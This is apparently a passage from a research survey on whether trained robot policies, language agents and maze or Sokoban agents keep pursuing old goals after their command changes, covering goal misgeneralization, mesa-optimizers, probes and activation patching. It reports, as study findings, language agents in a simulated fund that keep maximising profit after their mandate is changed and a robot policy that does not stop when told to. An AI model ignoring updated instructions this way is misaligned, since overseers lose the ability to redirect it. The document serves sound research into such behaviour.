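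In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 both to a policy that reached its goal wherever the goal was and to one that reliably went to the goal's old location. It gave only 0.07 to a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere.

The priors can change the verdict, especially when little behaviour has been observed. Suppose a corridor worker walks from cell 2 to cell 4. If an agent is equally likely to have either end as its goal and walks straight there, p_agent is 1/2. If a device has an independent, random direction for each of the three middle cells, this path requires "right" in two of them, so p_device is 1/4. The worker is then an agent with probability 2/3. If all five cells are possible goals, p_agent drops to 1/5 and the probability that the worker is an agent drops to 44%. If the two original goals are kept but half the device prior goes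 to the rule "always step right", p_device rises to 5/8, which also gives 44%.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments. Their comparison also can't establish that a goal is terminal, because an obedient worker that plans how to reach whatever goal the manager names would also count as an agent.

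## What trained policies do when the command changes mid-task

Researchers have changed the commands given to many trained robot policies and language agents, sometimes mid-task. Hardly any of these systems are feudal workers. Most of the robot policies learned by imitating the movements in recorded demonstrations and never received a reward. Their commands come from a person or, in one case, a planner.

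An imitator resembles a reward-blind worker because nothing in its training depends on what the task is for. But a feudal worker gets its pseudo-reward for reaching the goal by any route, whereas an imitator is trained only to copy the demonstrator's movements. Imitation may therefore produce more habits and fewer goals than feudal training, which limits how far the robot results apply to feudal workers.

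### Robots with a new instruction

*DeRail* has the most detailed experiments, which cover five robot policies. OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA also learn to predict how the scene will change.

The experimenters used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet or turning on a stove, that share one scene. The policy began one task, and after a fixed number of steps the experimenters replaced its instruction with the one for another task. It then had 300 steps to finish the new task. The table gives the success rate over all 90 ordered pairs of tasks.

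| Policy | Switch at step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1 | 22.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| π0 | 72.2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 13.3 |
| π0.5 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 52.2 | 34.4 |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4 | 82.2 | 67.8 | 58.9 |

Without a switch, these policies all have reported success rates above 95% on the same tasks. They do worse when the switch comes later, but this decline alone doesn't show that they are still pursuing the old task. Demonstrations begin with the arm in roughly the same position, so a policy may be unable to start the stove task with the arm beside the wine bottle.

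Some failures do look like persistence. In a second simulated setting, with three coloured blocks and a button, the experimenters counted how often a policy failed at the new task but completed a different one. Such cases made up 17.5% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, 17.0% of π0's and 14.6% of π0.5's, but only 1.3% of Fast-WAM's and 3.1% of LingBot-VA's. For π0, the share rose from zero after the earliest switches to 31.4% after the latest. Most failures, however, ended with no task completed, whereas a capable worker still pursuing the old task should have finished it.

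The experimenters also tested whether OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that controls a robot, would stop when told to. They gave it extra training that included 100 examples in which the instruction was "remain still" and the correct response was no movement, then interrupted each of the ten tasks with this instruction at five different points. Over the next 100 steps the gripper travelled 41 cm on average, and in all 50 trials it ended more than 10 cm from where it was at the interruption. The policy therefore didn't stop, but these figures don't show whether it was moving toward a goal, because they measure movement rather than progress on the old task.

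When "remain still" replaced the original instruction from the start on LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT without the extra training completed the original task only 9.2% of the time. When it first spent 25 steps on one of three tasks and then received "remain still", it completed that task in 90% to 100% of trials. The two tests cover different numbers of tasks, but the gap is what one would expect from the scene-driven worker in the corridor, which depends on its command in cell 2 and ignores it in cell 3.

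OpenVLA-OFT's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the image contributes to the model's computation, followed a similar pattern. When the instruction changed from the cream cheese to the wine bottle, or the reverse, attention stayed mostly on the gripper and the old object. Changing the instruction at step 24 moved attention about half as much as the same change did at the start (46% less in the main camera view and 55% less in the wrist view). The experimenters measured this on a single run of each of four tasks, and attention is only a rough guide to what determines an action.

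### Habit or a valued outcome

Retained context can't fully explain LingBot-VA's failures after a command change. The model carries context from one batch of movements to the next, which could preserve the old instruction, but it still failed 41% of the time after the latest switches, even though the experimenters had emptied its queue and cleared that context.

Clearing the context still leaves one record of the old task, the position of the arm. A gripper beside the bowl is good evidence that the robot was on its way there. To separate the effect of the arm's position from any memory of the old instruction, the experimenters ran a version of the block-and-button test with no old instruction. They placed the arm partway along the usual path to one object, then gave the policy a single instruction about another. π0.5 succeeded in 23.3% of trials when the arm started in the early part of the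 path, 5.8% in the middle and 0.8% near the end. These failures can't be explained by a cached or remembered command, since the policy had received no earlier one.

A set of experiments with a bowl helps to separate the two remaining possibilities, the habit and the fixed destination. The arm started partway to the bowl, in 20 slightly different arrangements, and the instruction was "remain still". OpenVLA-OFT lifted the bowl all 20 times. When the experimenters masked everything in the camera images except the robot and the bowl, hiding the plate where the bowl was supposed to go, it still lifted the bowl 17 times. When they froze both cameras on the opening images, it never lifted the bowl, but this result is less telling because a worker aiming for the bowl would also need to see it.

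The experimenters then started the arm 5 or 10 cm above its default pose, with normal camera images. The policy never lifted the bowl, and in all 40 trials the gripper ended up nearest to the path that demonstrators take when they turn on the stove. A worker that valued having the bowl in the air should have reached for it from there too. The policy may have lacked the skill to do so from an unfamiliar pose, but that wouldn't explain why it drifted towards the stove path. A trajectory prior explains both results, because under it the arm's position determines which task the policy performs.

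After 25 steps of a task, the experimenters shifted the gripper by up to 3 cm and told the policy to remain still. It completed the old task in 88% to 100% of trials, so it must have corrected for the shift rather than repeating a fixed series of movements. This is a limited kind of outcome dependence that a visually guided habit could produce. A stronger test would move the bowl across the table after the command changes, or block the usual way to it. If the policy followed the bowl or found another route, habit would be a much less convincing explanation.

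### Exaggerating what is left of the command

The correction method in *DeRail*, Counterfactual Action Steering, needs no retraining. At each decision it asks the policy for its movement under the new instruction. It also asks, with the same camera images, for the movement under every other instruction whose demonstrations pass close to the gripper's current position. It then exaggerates the difference:

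a_final = a_new + Σ w_h (a_new − a_h)

Here a_new is the movement under the new instruction, a_h is the movement under a competing instruction h, and the weight w_h is larger when the gripper is closer to the demonstrations of h. Suppose the old instruction moves the gripper 10 mm to the right, and the new one moves it 8 mm to the right and 2 mm forward. With a weight of 0.6, the corrected movement is 6.8 mm to the right and 3.2 mm forward. The robot still moves mostly to the right, but it turns towards the new object faster than it would without the correction.

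In the middle range of the block-and-button test, the correction raised π0.5's success from 5.8% to 54.6%. The gain on LIBERO-Goal was smaller, from 34.4% to 44.4% for switches at step 25. On a real arm that had to change from one coloured block to another, π0 succeeded in 52 of 80 trials with the correction and 22 of 80 without it. The direction of the correction matters, since reversing it lowered π0's success in the middle range from 6.7% to zero. Just enlarging the movement under the new instruction also made performance worse.

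These gains are evidence against a worker that pursues a fixed destination and ignores commands. Such a worker would make the same movement under both instructions, so the difference would be zero and the correction would do nothing. The policies must therefore have kept some dependence on the command, but too little to turn the arm by itself. Measurements inside π0.5 fit this. As the gripper approached an object, the differences between instructions kept about 95% of their size in the part of the network that processes language, but shrank to less than a fifth in the part that generates movements. A worker that gives some weight to the old outcome and some to the command could also produce a small difference, so the correction doesn't rule out an old goal that is partly terminal.

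Retraining helps too. The experimenters trained π0.5 further on its successful corrected runs, then tested it without the correction. Its success in the early range rose from 23.3% to 57.1%, compared with 32.5% after training on the same number of successful runs made without the correction. In the middle range, which the extra training hadn't included, success rose from 5.8% to 23.8%. Practice at changing course should alter a habit in this way, but it might also alter a fixed destination.

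### Blank and nonsense instructions

A policy is most likely to form such a habit where the scene already reveals the task. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) trained robot policies with the instruction hidden throughout. On three groups of LIBERO tasks where each scene has only one task, these policies succeeded 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of the time, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for policies that could read the instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share the same scene, hiding the instruction lowered success from 97.4% to 9.8%.

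Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with conditional mutual information, the measure of command dependence used for the corridor. It has an upper limit:

I(A; G | S) ≤ H(G | S)

The right-hand side is the entropy of the command given the scene, or how uncertain an observer who has seen the scene would be about the command. If a bottle on the table always comes with the instruction to pick it up, this entropy is zero. The instruction then adds no information beyond the scene in the training data, as in the corridor when the manager gives only one command. Because the limit applies only to the training data, it explains why a policy might not learn to use its instruction, but not what the policy will do when someone gives it an instruction that doesn't match the scene.

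In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket with nonsense strings such as "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movements as before. Here the scene was apparently enough to select the task. They also tested whether the robot's behavior depended on the outcome. When they swapped the dressing for a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the robot closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood, and when they moved the bottle, the robot reached for the old place.

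A worker that valued having the dressing in the basket would gain nothing by grasping air. But the policy may have failed to detect that the bottle was gone, and the published evidence for these failures is a few illustrated examples. Still, the policies seem more likely to have remembered a movement than a goal, because the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 simulator distance units from its usual place, and π0.5 succeeded only up to about 0.4.

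Training data can evidently make a policy depend on its command. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built training scenes in which many different tasks were possible, with an average entropy of 3.78 bits compared with 0.88 bits for LIBERO. They scored how often a policy attempted the right action, such as reaching for the correct object, even if it then failed. In familiar layouts, π0.5 scored between 84% and 100%, depending on the type of scene, but only between 6% and 20% with an empty instruction.

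A policy can depend on a command without pursuing what the command names. When Guo and colleagues swapped the positions of the objects in a scene about spatial relations, π0's score fell from 98.2% to zero and π0.5's from 99.1% to 45.5%. π0 seems to have used the instruction as a label for a learned movement, much as the command selects half of the corridor worker's table. A training method from *LangForce* rewards a network for making its movements reveal the instruction, but it didn't help with swapped objects in another scene, where the score was 6.3% with or without it.

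In all three studies the instruction was blank, nonsensical or hidden from the start, so no earlier command could remain in a cache or memory. Their results support the scene-driven account for policies trained on scenes with a single obvious task. But none of them removed or corrupted the instruction partway through a task. Changing it then would show whether the policies in *RoboFollow*, which need their instruction at the start, still need it once the arm is close to an object.

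### A planner that the robot could ignore

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is closer to a feudal agent. A planner writes a series of waypoints, and an executor generates the movements between them. Each waypoint specifies a target position for the arm, whether the gripper should be open, and how many steps to take. The executor learns by imitation and, unlike a strict feudal worker, also sees the overall instruction.

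Xie and colleagues replaced each target position with the arm's position at the start of that segment, which amounts to an order to stay put. On a set of long tasks, the robot succeeded 91.0% of the time with either the real targets or the replacements. The executor starts from random noise, so its movements vary slightly from run to run. Replacing the targets changed its movements 0.6% as much as redrawing this noise did. Swapping the main camera image changed them 2.81 times as much as redrawing the noise, and swapping the instruction changed them 1.58 times as much.

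The executor didn't rely on the planner's targets because it could work out where to go from the images and the instruction. If the planner had changed the waypoint mid-task, the robot would have appeared to persist with the old one, but not because it valued it. FuN's design prevents the worker from bypassing its goals this completely.

The first attempt to make the executor use its targets made it rely on them too much. Xie and colleagues fed the distance to the target into every layer of the network. This distance is roughly the sum of the movements the executor has to produce, so it could nearly infer them without using the scene. The executor now scored high on command dependence, since erasing the target changed its movements 348% as much as redrawing the noise, but its success rate was only 15%.

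In the final version, training added random noise to the targets and sometimes hid them, and the targets affected only the early, rough stage of generating each movement. Success rose to 96.2%, and erasing the targets now lowered it by 7.4 percentage points, so even the redesigned executor succeeded almost 89% of the time when told to stay put.

An outdated waypoint in the cache can't explain these successes, because the experimenters had overwritten every target. The original executor also doesn't seem to pursue a single fixed destination, since it responded strongly when the instruction changed. Its behaviour most resembles the scene-driven worker's, if the instruction counts as part of the scene. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once. Erasing the targets is also a weaker test than replacing them with conflicting ones. Giving the executor a waypoint from a different task while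 keeping the instruction the same would show which it follows.

### A trading agent with a new mandate

Language agents learn from large amounts of text and then from further training that usually includes rewards, so they aren't pure imitators. They can also read what a goal is for. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put several of them in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent to maximise profit in its system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the rest of the conversation. After 15 steps, they changed the goal in the prompt, unannounced, to minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The record of the first 15 steps stayed in the conversation, and the agent traded for ten more steps.

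GPT-5.1, the other GPT models tested, and both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably switched to cutting emissions straight away. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually switched. In one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and decided to sell its high-emission shares. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

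The models that didn't switch were shown the new goal at every step, so a stale command can't explain their behavior. Surviving memory could, because the conversation still contained 15 steps of reasoning about profit. The models may have continued the pattern in that record. They may also have treated the record as evidence about the goal, since an agent could reasonably suspect a single line that conflicts with everything it has done so far. In that case they would resemble the obedient worker with a noisy channel, which doubts a command it rarely receives.

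Another experiment makes a fixed attachment to profit unlikely, at least for Qwen3-235B. The system prompt asked for profit throughout, but the first 30 steps of the conversation came from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, that had drifted towards green investments. When Qwen3-235B took over, it continued in that direction. Across the two experiments, then, it favoured profit after a record of profit-seeking and low emissions after a record of green investing. Qwen3-235B does not generally neglect the system prompt, however. When a user message contradicted the prompt at the start of a fresh conversation, it followed the prompt more often than any other model except the GPT ones.

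One complication is that stakeholders in both experiments also sent the agent messages pressing it to abandon its current goal, so after the reversal they pressed it to return to profit. Pressure alone didn't make Qwen3-235B abandon its goal when that goal was profit and the record was its own. Menon and colleagues didn't run the matching control for the reversal, in which an agent would start afresh with the emissions goal and receive the same pressure to make money.

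The most useful missing test would be to delete the first 15 steps from the conversation and keep the new prompt. If the agent then switched to the new goal, its memory of those steps had probably kept it on the old one. A fund full of oil shares, like the position of a robot's arm, is also a trace of the old goal, and it would remain after the text was deleted. The experimenters would therefore have to compare agents that start with the old shares and agents that start with cash.

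Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents drop a means once it has served its purpose. The system prompt set profit as the main goal but told the agent to first cut the whole fund's emissions below a certain level, and explained how reaching that level would help the fund. This comes close to a test of upstream sensitivity, although the prompt also told the agent to change course once the fund reached that level. GPT-4o-mini sometimes missed the end of the emissions phase, and in one run it was still recommending low-emission shares two steps later. Most newer models identified the end of the phase, but some of them, including Qwen3-235B, still had high drift scores afterwards.

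Those scores partly reflect how Menon and colleagues measured drift. They scored the portfolio from 0 (all the money was in shares that suited the current goal) to 1 (none was). An agent that put every new dollar into profitable shares but still had 90% of its money in the old green ones would score 0.9. Qwen3-235B behaved similarly in one run. It correctly stated that profit was now the only objective and called two of its green holdings "prime candidates for sale", but kept them because nobody had told it to sell.

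## Finding the goal inside the network

Experimenters can't always block a worker's route or move its destination. Without such tests, a worker following a habit may look the same as one heading for a fixed destination, but the two may still differ inside the network. When a neural network processes an input, each of its units takes on a number, called an activation. Experimenters can record these activations and change them while the network is running.

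Suppose the manager switches the command from "right end" to "left end" while the worker is in cell 3. If the worker executes commands, the activations that determine its next step depend on the current command, so they change too. If the right end has become a terminal goal, the network still represents the right end as its destination, or still assigns a high value to getting there, and uses this to choose a route. A trajectory prior requires no such destination or value, because the look of cell 3 leads directly to a step right. Even if the network represents the right end, that representation needn't affect what the worker does.

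Experimenters who find a representation of the right goal still have to show that the worker uses it. To do that, they have to change the representation and see where the worker goes.

### Reading a goal from the activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that experimenters train on a network's activations. For each possible answer k, it computes a score w_k · h by multiplying each activation in h by a learned weight in w_k and adding up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest score. If a probe can predict from the worker's activations which end the command named, those activations contain information about the command.

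A probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons. It may compute the answer itself from information about the scene, so experimenters often train a second probe on the network's raw input and compare the two. It may also memorise its training examples, which experimenters can check by training it on randomly assigned labels. Since the command is one of the worker's inputs, a probe will usually detect the command somewhere in the network, even if the worker ignores it.

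In ordinary corridor episodes, an obedient worker with the command "right end" is heading for the right end and is about to step right, so a probe that seems to detect the destination may be detecting the command or the next step instead. The experimenters need episodes in which these differ, for example because a barrier forces the worker to step sideways first.

Attention weights can mislead in a similar way. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined whether a policy planned its routes through a set of 256 landmarks. The policy was attending to the area around the goal rather than working out a route. In two trained networks, the landmark nearest the goal, whose choice doesn't depend on the agent's position, received 2.52 and 1.85 times as much attention as chance would give it. The landmark on the best route received 1.59 and 1.43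 times as much, which would have looked like planning without that comparison.

### Instructions that a robot encodes but doesn't follow

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared what robot policies encode with what they do. They used LIBERO-Object, which has ten simulated scenes with groceries and a basket. In each scene, the robot usually has to put a particular object, such as the ketchup, in the basket. They kept the scene the same but named another visible object within reach, such as the milk, in the instruction. They tested π0.5, Fast-WAM, LingBot-VA and GR00T N1.7, another vision-language-action model, and repeated the test with two of them on a real robot. The table gives percentages of trials.

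| Policy | Went for the named object | Completed the named task | Went for the usual object | Completed the usual task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Fast-WAM, simulated | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
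| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

The robot never received the usual instruction in these episodes, and the arm started in its ordinary position. So the persistence must come from training, not from an outdated cache or memory.

It doesn't look much like a fixed destination either. The usual object differs from scene to scene, and a policy that valued ketchup for its own sake should have gone for the ketchup wherever it saw some. The scene might still select a goal rather than just a movement. Moving the usual object to an unfamiliar spot while naming a different object would help distinguish these two possibilities, but Jiang and colleagues kept each layout fixed.

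The policies did respond to some changes in language. When a random sentence replaced the instruction, success at the usual task fell from 98.2–100% to 49.2–87.0%. Jiang and colleagues also used each model's own output step to turn its intermediate activations into movements. Random sentences changed these movements most, followed by naming another visible object, then naming an absent one. This analysis used one successful run per model. It measured only the size of each change, so it doesn't show whether the movement turned towards the named object.

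Jiang and colleagues trained probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that identified the named object almost perfectly. This shows that neither network had lost the name altogether, but the task was easy because the probes used activations from the instruction's own words, and only the object's name varied between instructions. Jiang and colleagues tested the probes on held-out examples but report no control with random labels.

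Jiang and colleagues' other measurements are consistent with a trajectory prior. Fine-tuning on the robot tasks made the activations for the instruction vary more with the scene and less with the named object. In one example, when the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, attention stayed on the tomato sauce, much like the lingering attention in *DeRail*. The instruction accounted for only about a fifth to a quarter of the measured input to movement generation on the LIBERO tasks. But Jiang and colleagues never altered an activation, and they acknowledge that their results don't establish why the policies fail to follow the instruction.

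### Swapping activations between commands

Activation patching tests whether a network uses a representation. Experimenters run the worker under "left end" and record its activations. They then run it under "right end", replacing some of its activations with the recorded ones. If the worker goes left, the substituted activations carry a signal that it uses.

The result depends on which layers the experimenters change. A network's last layers may encode little more than the next movement. Suppose the experimenters recorded those layers as the scene-driven worker stepped left from cell 2, then inserted the recording when the worker was in cell 3. The worker would step left there too, even though it has no goal.

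Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) illustrate this problem in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then gave the robot another scene and another instruction. At every step, they used the recorded activations to overwrite those in two late layers of the part of the network that generates movements. Across 1,968 episodes, the arm's movements were closer to the recorded task than to the instructed one 99.6% of the time. Random changes of the same size didn't have this effect.

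Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recorded task, using a real arm. With the recorded activations inserted, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials and grasped whatever was there or closed on empty air. They conclude that the network stores movements tied to fixed coordinates. That seems right for these layers, but inserting late activations at every step is close to playing back a recording. Without the inserted activations, the same policy went to the object's new position, so the policy as a whole did respond to the object's location.

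In another experiment, they gave the policies an empty instruction and edited the activations where the instruction would normally be, in the part of the network that processes language and images. In four of the five policies they tested, this made the robot select the intended task again, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. The goal therefore seems to enter these four policies through the instruction, as command execution predicts. However, the edit didn't have to overcome a conflicting instruction, so this doesn't show that it could redirect a robot already persisting with another task.

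A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the information it replaces might, for instance, also reach the output through other layers. *STAGE* (2026) patched one layer of OpenVLA with activations from a run that named a different target. A probe could read the target from that layer, but the movement shifted towards the one for the new target in only 37% of 100 examples. *STAGE* treats this as a preliminary check, not as proof that the policy ignores the information.

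*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) reports such redundancy in the language model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The model wrote programs from a list of steps, such as checking whether any words were palindromes. The researchers found 122 attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier text, whose outputs encoded the next step. When they prevented these heads from reading the task, the model could still mostly carry out the step. Its performance fell sharply only when they did the same to a larger set of 250.

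When Sen Sharma and colleagues copied these heads' outputs from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the same step in C++ up to 96% of the time. A second language model judged the results and gave credit for partial matches. Because the two languages need different code, the heads must encode something more general than the next few words. The late-layer patches in π0.5 lacked this generality, and the arm repeated the old movement even when the object had moved.

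The encoding also lasted while the model wrote the code for a step, as a stored goal would. But this kind of network can't carry an internal state forward over many words, and Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that it keeps looking the step up in the prompt. When they changed what the heads read from the prompt partway through a step, the model switched to a different step. A lasting representation of the right goal is therefore evidence of a terminal goal only if the worker can no longer read the old command anywhere.

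### Redirecting trained agents

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to locate and alter a goal in a trained agent. It used a maze-solving network from Langosco and colleagues that had been rewarded during training for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 at one layer, that tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds to a map of the maze.

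Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in other mazes. At the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, this changed the agent's most likely action in 40% of cases when the cheese had been in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it had been in the same place. They could also often make the agent walk to a particular part of the maze by manually setting one activation in the corresponding part of one channel to a high value.

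The agent found its way through the maze to the new place, so the edit redirected competent behaviour rather than just triggering a movement. But the edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the actual cheese also worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

The pull towards the corner is more relevant to terminalization, since during training the corner was only where the cheese happened to be. Mini and colleagues tried to control this pull by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's activations or subtracting it from them. They computed a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version in which the path reached further into the corner. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely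 to. They had found a way to strengthen the pull but had not found any representation that normally produced it, so the pull could still be a habit.

Later studies of Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares, give better evidence of planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a trained network represented its actions about 50 steps ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read, for each square, which way the agent would next step onto it and which way the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than ones that received only the picture of the board.

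Bush and colleagues then used the probes' weights to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short and a long route. They added the weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for a suitable direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer they edited, this worked 90.1% to 98.8% of the time for the agent's own route, compared with 27.8% to 33.7% for random edits of similar size. For box-pushing routes, it worked 56.2% to 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% to 31.5% for random edits.

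This is good evidence that the agent uses the plan, since it still solved the puzzle after the edits. But the edits changed only how the agent got the boxes onto the targets, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the goal itself.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a network of this type builds its plans. Particular channels represent moves in particular directions. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, and removes paths that run into obstacles. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement made the agent take a different action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% when the researchers used probes. They argue that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

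The researchers describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that searches for ways to reach an objective of its own, as *Risks from Learned Optimization* predicted. Its preferences differ slightly from the training reward. The reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for each move, but the plan's activations don't include this penalty. The network tends to take shorter routes only because the two halves of a shorter route meet sooner. The network shows that training can produce a planner nobody designed, but not that training can make a network value a means as an end in itself. Its plans start from the target squares it sees on each new board, so its goal depends on its input, as an obedient worker's does.

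### Value estimates under different commands

Comparing a critic's estimates of the return under two commands may not show what the worker values. For an obedient worker in cell 3, an accurate critic estimates a return of 1 under "right end" and 0.81 under "left end".

For the fixed-destination worker, the critic's estimate under "left end" depends on its training. If the critic has only encountered "right end", it may treat the new command the same way and estimate 1. If it has had enough practice predicting this worker's pseudo-reward under "left end", it estimates 0, because the worker will go to cell 4 and stay there. The worker's destination is the same in both cases, and the worker needn't use the critic's prediction to choose its steps.

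A critic may predict value well by calculating something else. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the Sokoban network's critic mostly counts the active squares in its plan.

The numbers the worker compares when it chooses a step are more useful. If experimenters can find them, they might detect a terminal goal too weak to affect behaviour. In the earlier mixed-motives example, a worker that valued visiting the right end at only 0.1 still obeyed "left end" in cell 3. But it would value stepping right first at about 0.756, compared with 0.656 for a fully obedient worker. To confirm that this difference mattered, the experimenters would have to increase the difference inside the network and see whether the worker started making the detour.

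### A protocol for a reward-blind worker

A small experiment on the two-lane corridor could combine these methods, using a third command that names a cell in the second lane.

1. Train several networks on pseudo-reward alone. Some get the commands equally often, and others get "right end" 99% of the time. Train two comparison networks as well. One gets its pseudo-reward at the right end whatever the command, which should produce a fixed destination. The other copies successful walks in which the command never changes, which should produce a scene-driven habit.
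2. Switch the command to "left end" in cell 3, overwrite the cache and clear the memory. The networks that still go right are the ones to investigate.
3. Train probes for the destination on episodes in which the command, the next step and the place the worker finally reaches differ. Compare them with probes trained on the raw input and on random labels.
4. Change what the probes find, and compare the effect with random changes of the same size. Make each change in a position from which the new destination requires different steps from those in the recorded run.

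The three kinds of worker should then respond differently. In the table, each worker is in cell 3, has the command "left end", and has no memory of earlier commands.

| Change inside the network | Obedient worker | Fixed-destination worker | Scene-driven worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the encoding of "left end" with that of "right end" | Goes right | Still goes right | Still goes right |
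| Move the encoded destination to the second lane | Finds a route there | Finds a route there | Has no encoded destination to move |
| Erase any encoding of the right end as the destination | Still goes left | Stops heading right | Still steps right |

The last row matters most for a worker that has kept going right. If erasing the encoded destination makes it stop going right, the encoding was driving it. If it then goes to the left end, the stored destination had been overriding the command. But the erasure might also have damaged its ability to navigate, so the experimenters should check that it can still reach the second lane when they change the encoded destination to that lane.

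If the worker keeps stepping right, the result is less conclusive. It may do so out of habit, or it may have a second copy of the destination that the experimenters missed, just as the language model had a second copy of its next step. The comparison networks help by showing whether the method can find a fixed destination in a network trained to have one.

Nobody appears to have run this protocol on a reward-blind worker, although suitable systems exist. Director's reward-blind worker receives its goal as a separate input, which experimenters could replace. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) describes a lower-level policy that also takes an encoded subgoal from a higher level, so the encoding would be easy to swap. However, that policy learns by copying recorded actions rather than from a pseudo-reward, which may make habits more likely.

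## Useless subgoals pursued by networks with no manager

Nobody has run such a protocol on a feudal worker, but several experiments have tested whether a network with no manager stops pursuing a subgoal that has become useless. Most of these networks learned from the task reward, so training could have taught them what the subgoal was for. It is therefore more surprising when they keep pursuing it than when a reward-blind worker does, since the worker had no chance to learn this.

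### More keys than chests

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues built a maze game called Keys and Chests, based on a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett. The agent picks up keys by walking over them, uses up one key to open each chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

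The agent may have come to value keys for their own sake. But it also never had to learn during training when keys stop being useful. In a training maze with, say, three keys and six chests, there is always a chest for every key the agent hasn't picked up. The rules "take every key" and "take a key if there is a chest for it" therefore lead to the same moves in every training maze. With six keys and three chests, they lead to different moves once the agent has taken three keys.

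This explains how the agent could end up with the simpler rule, but not how the network implements it. The network might assign a value to having keys, or just move the agent towards anything that looks like a key.

The detours are weak evidence that the agent strongly values keys, because they barely reduce its discounted return. Langosco and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.999. Suppose the agent holds a key, the last chest is 5 steps away, a spare key is 10 steps away in the opposite direction, and opening the chest ends the level. Going straight to the chest is worth 0.999⁵, or about 0.995. Fetching the spare key first delays the chest to step 25, when it is worth about 0.975. An agent would make this detour if it valued a spare key at about 2% of a chest or more. At the corridor's discount factor of 0.9, it would have to value the key at about one and a half chests.

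Occasionally the agent gave up much more. The game displays the keys the agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent would spend the rest of the episode trying to reach them, leaving chests unopened. This counts against the idea that it valued having keys, since it already had these. It seems to have been drawn to the sight of a key, though it could have valued picking up keys and mistaken the display for part of the maze. The network also had no memory and saw only the current screen, so it couldn't detect that it was making no progress.

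### Shields after the monsters have gone

A similar experiment tests the missing-lesson explanation more directly. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a grid where an apple gave a reward of 1 and a collision with a monster gave −1. Shields gave no reward, but if a monster hit a shielded agent, the collision destroyed both the monster and the shield. The experimenters trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then tested it on 200-step episodes.

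By step 25, trained agents had often destroyed all the monsters, so further shields were useless. The agent trained on short episodes still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, removed the problem almost entirely. Once the monsters were gone, these agents picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

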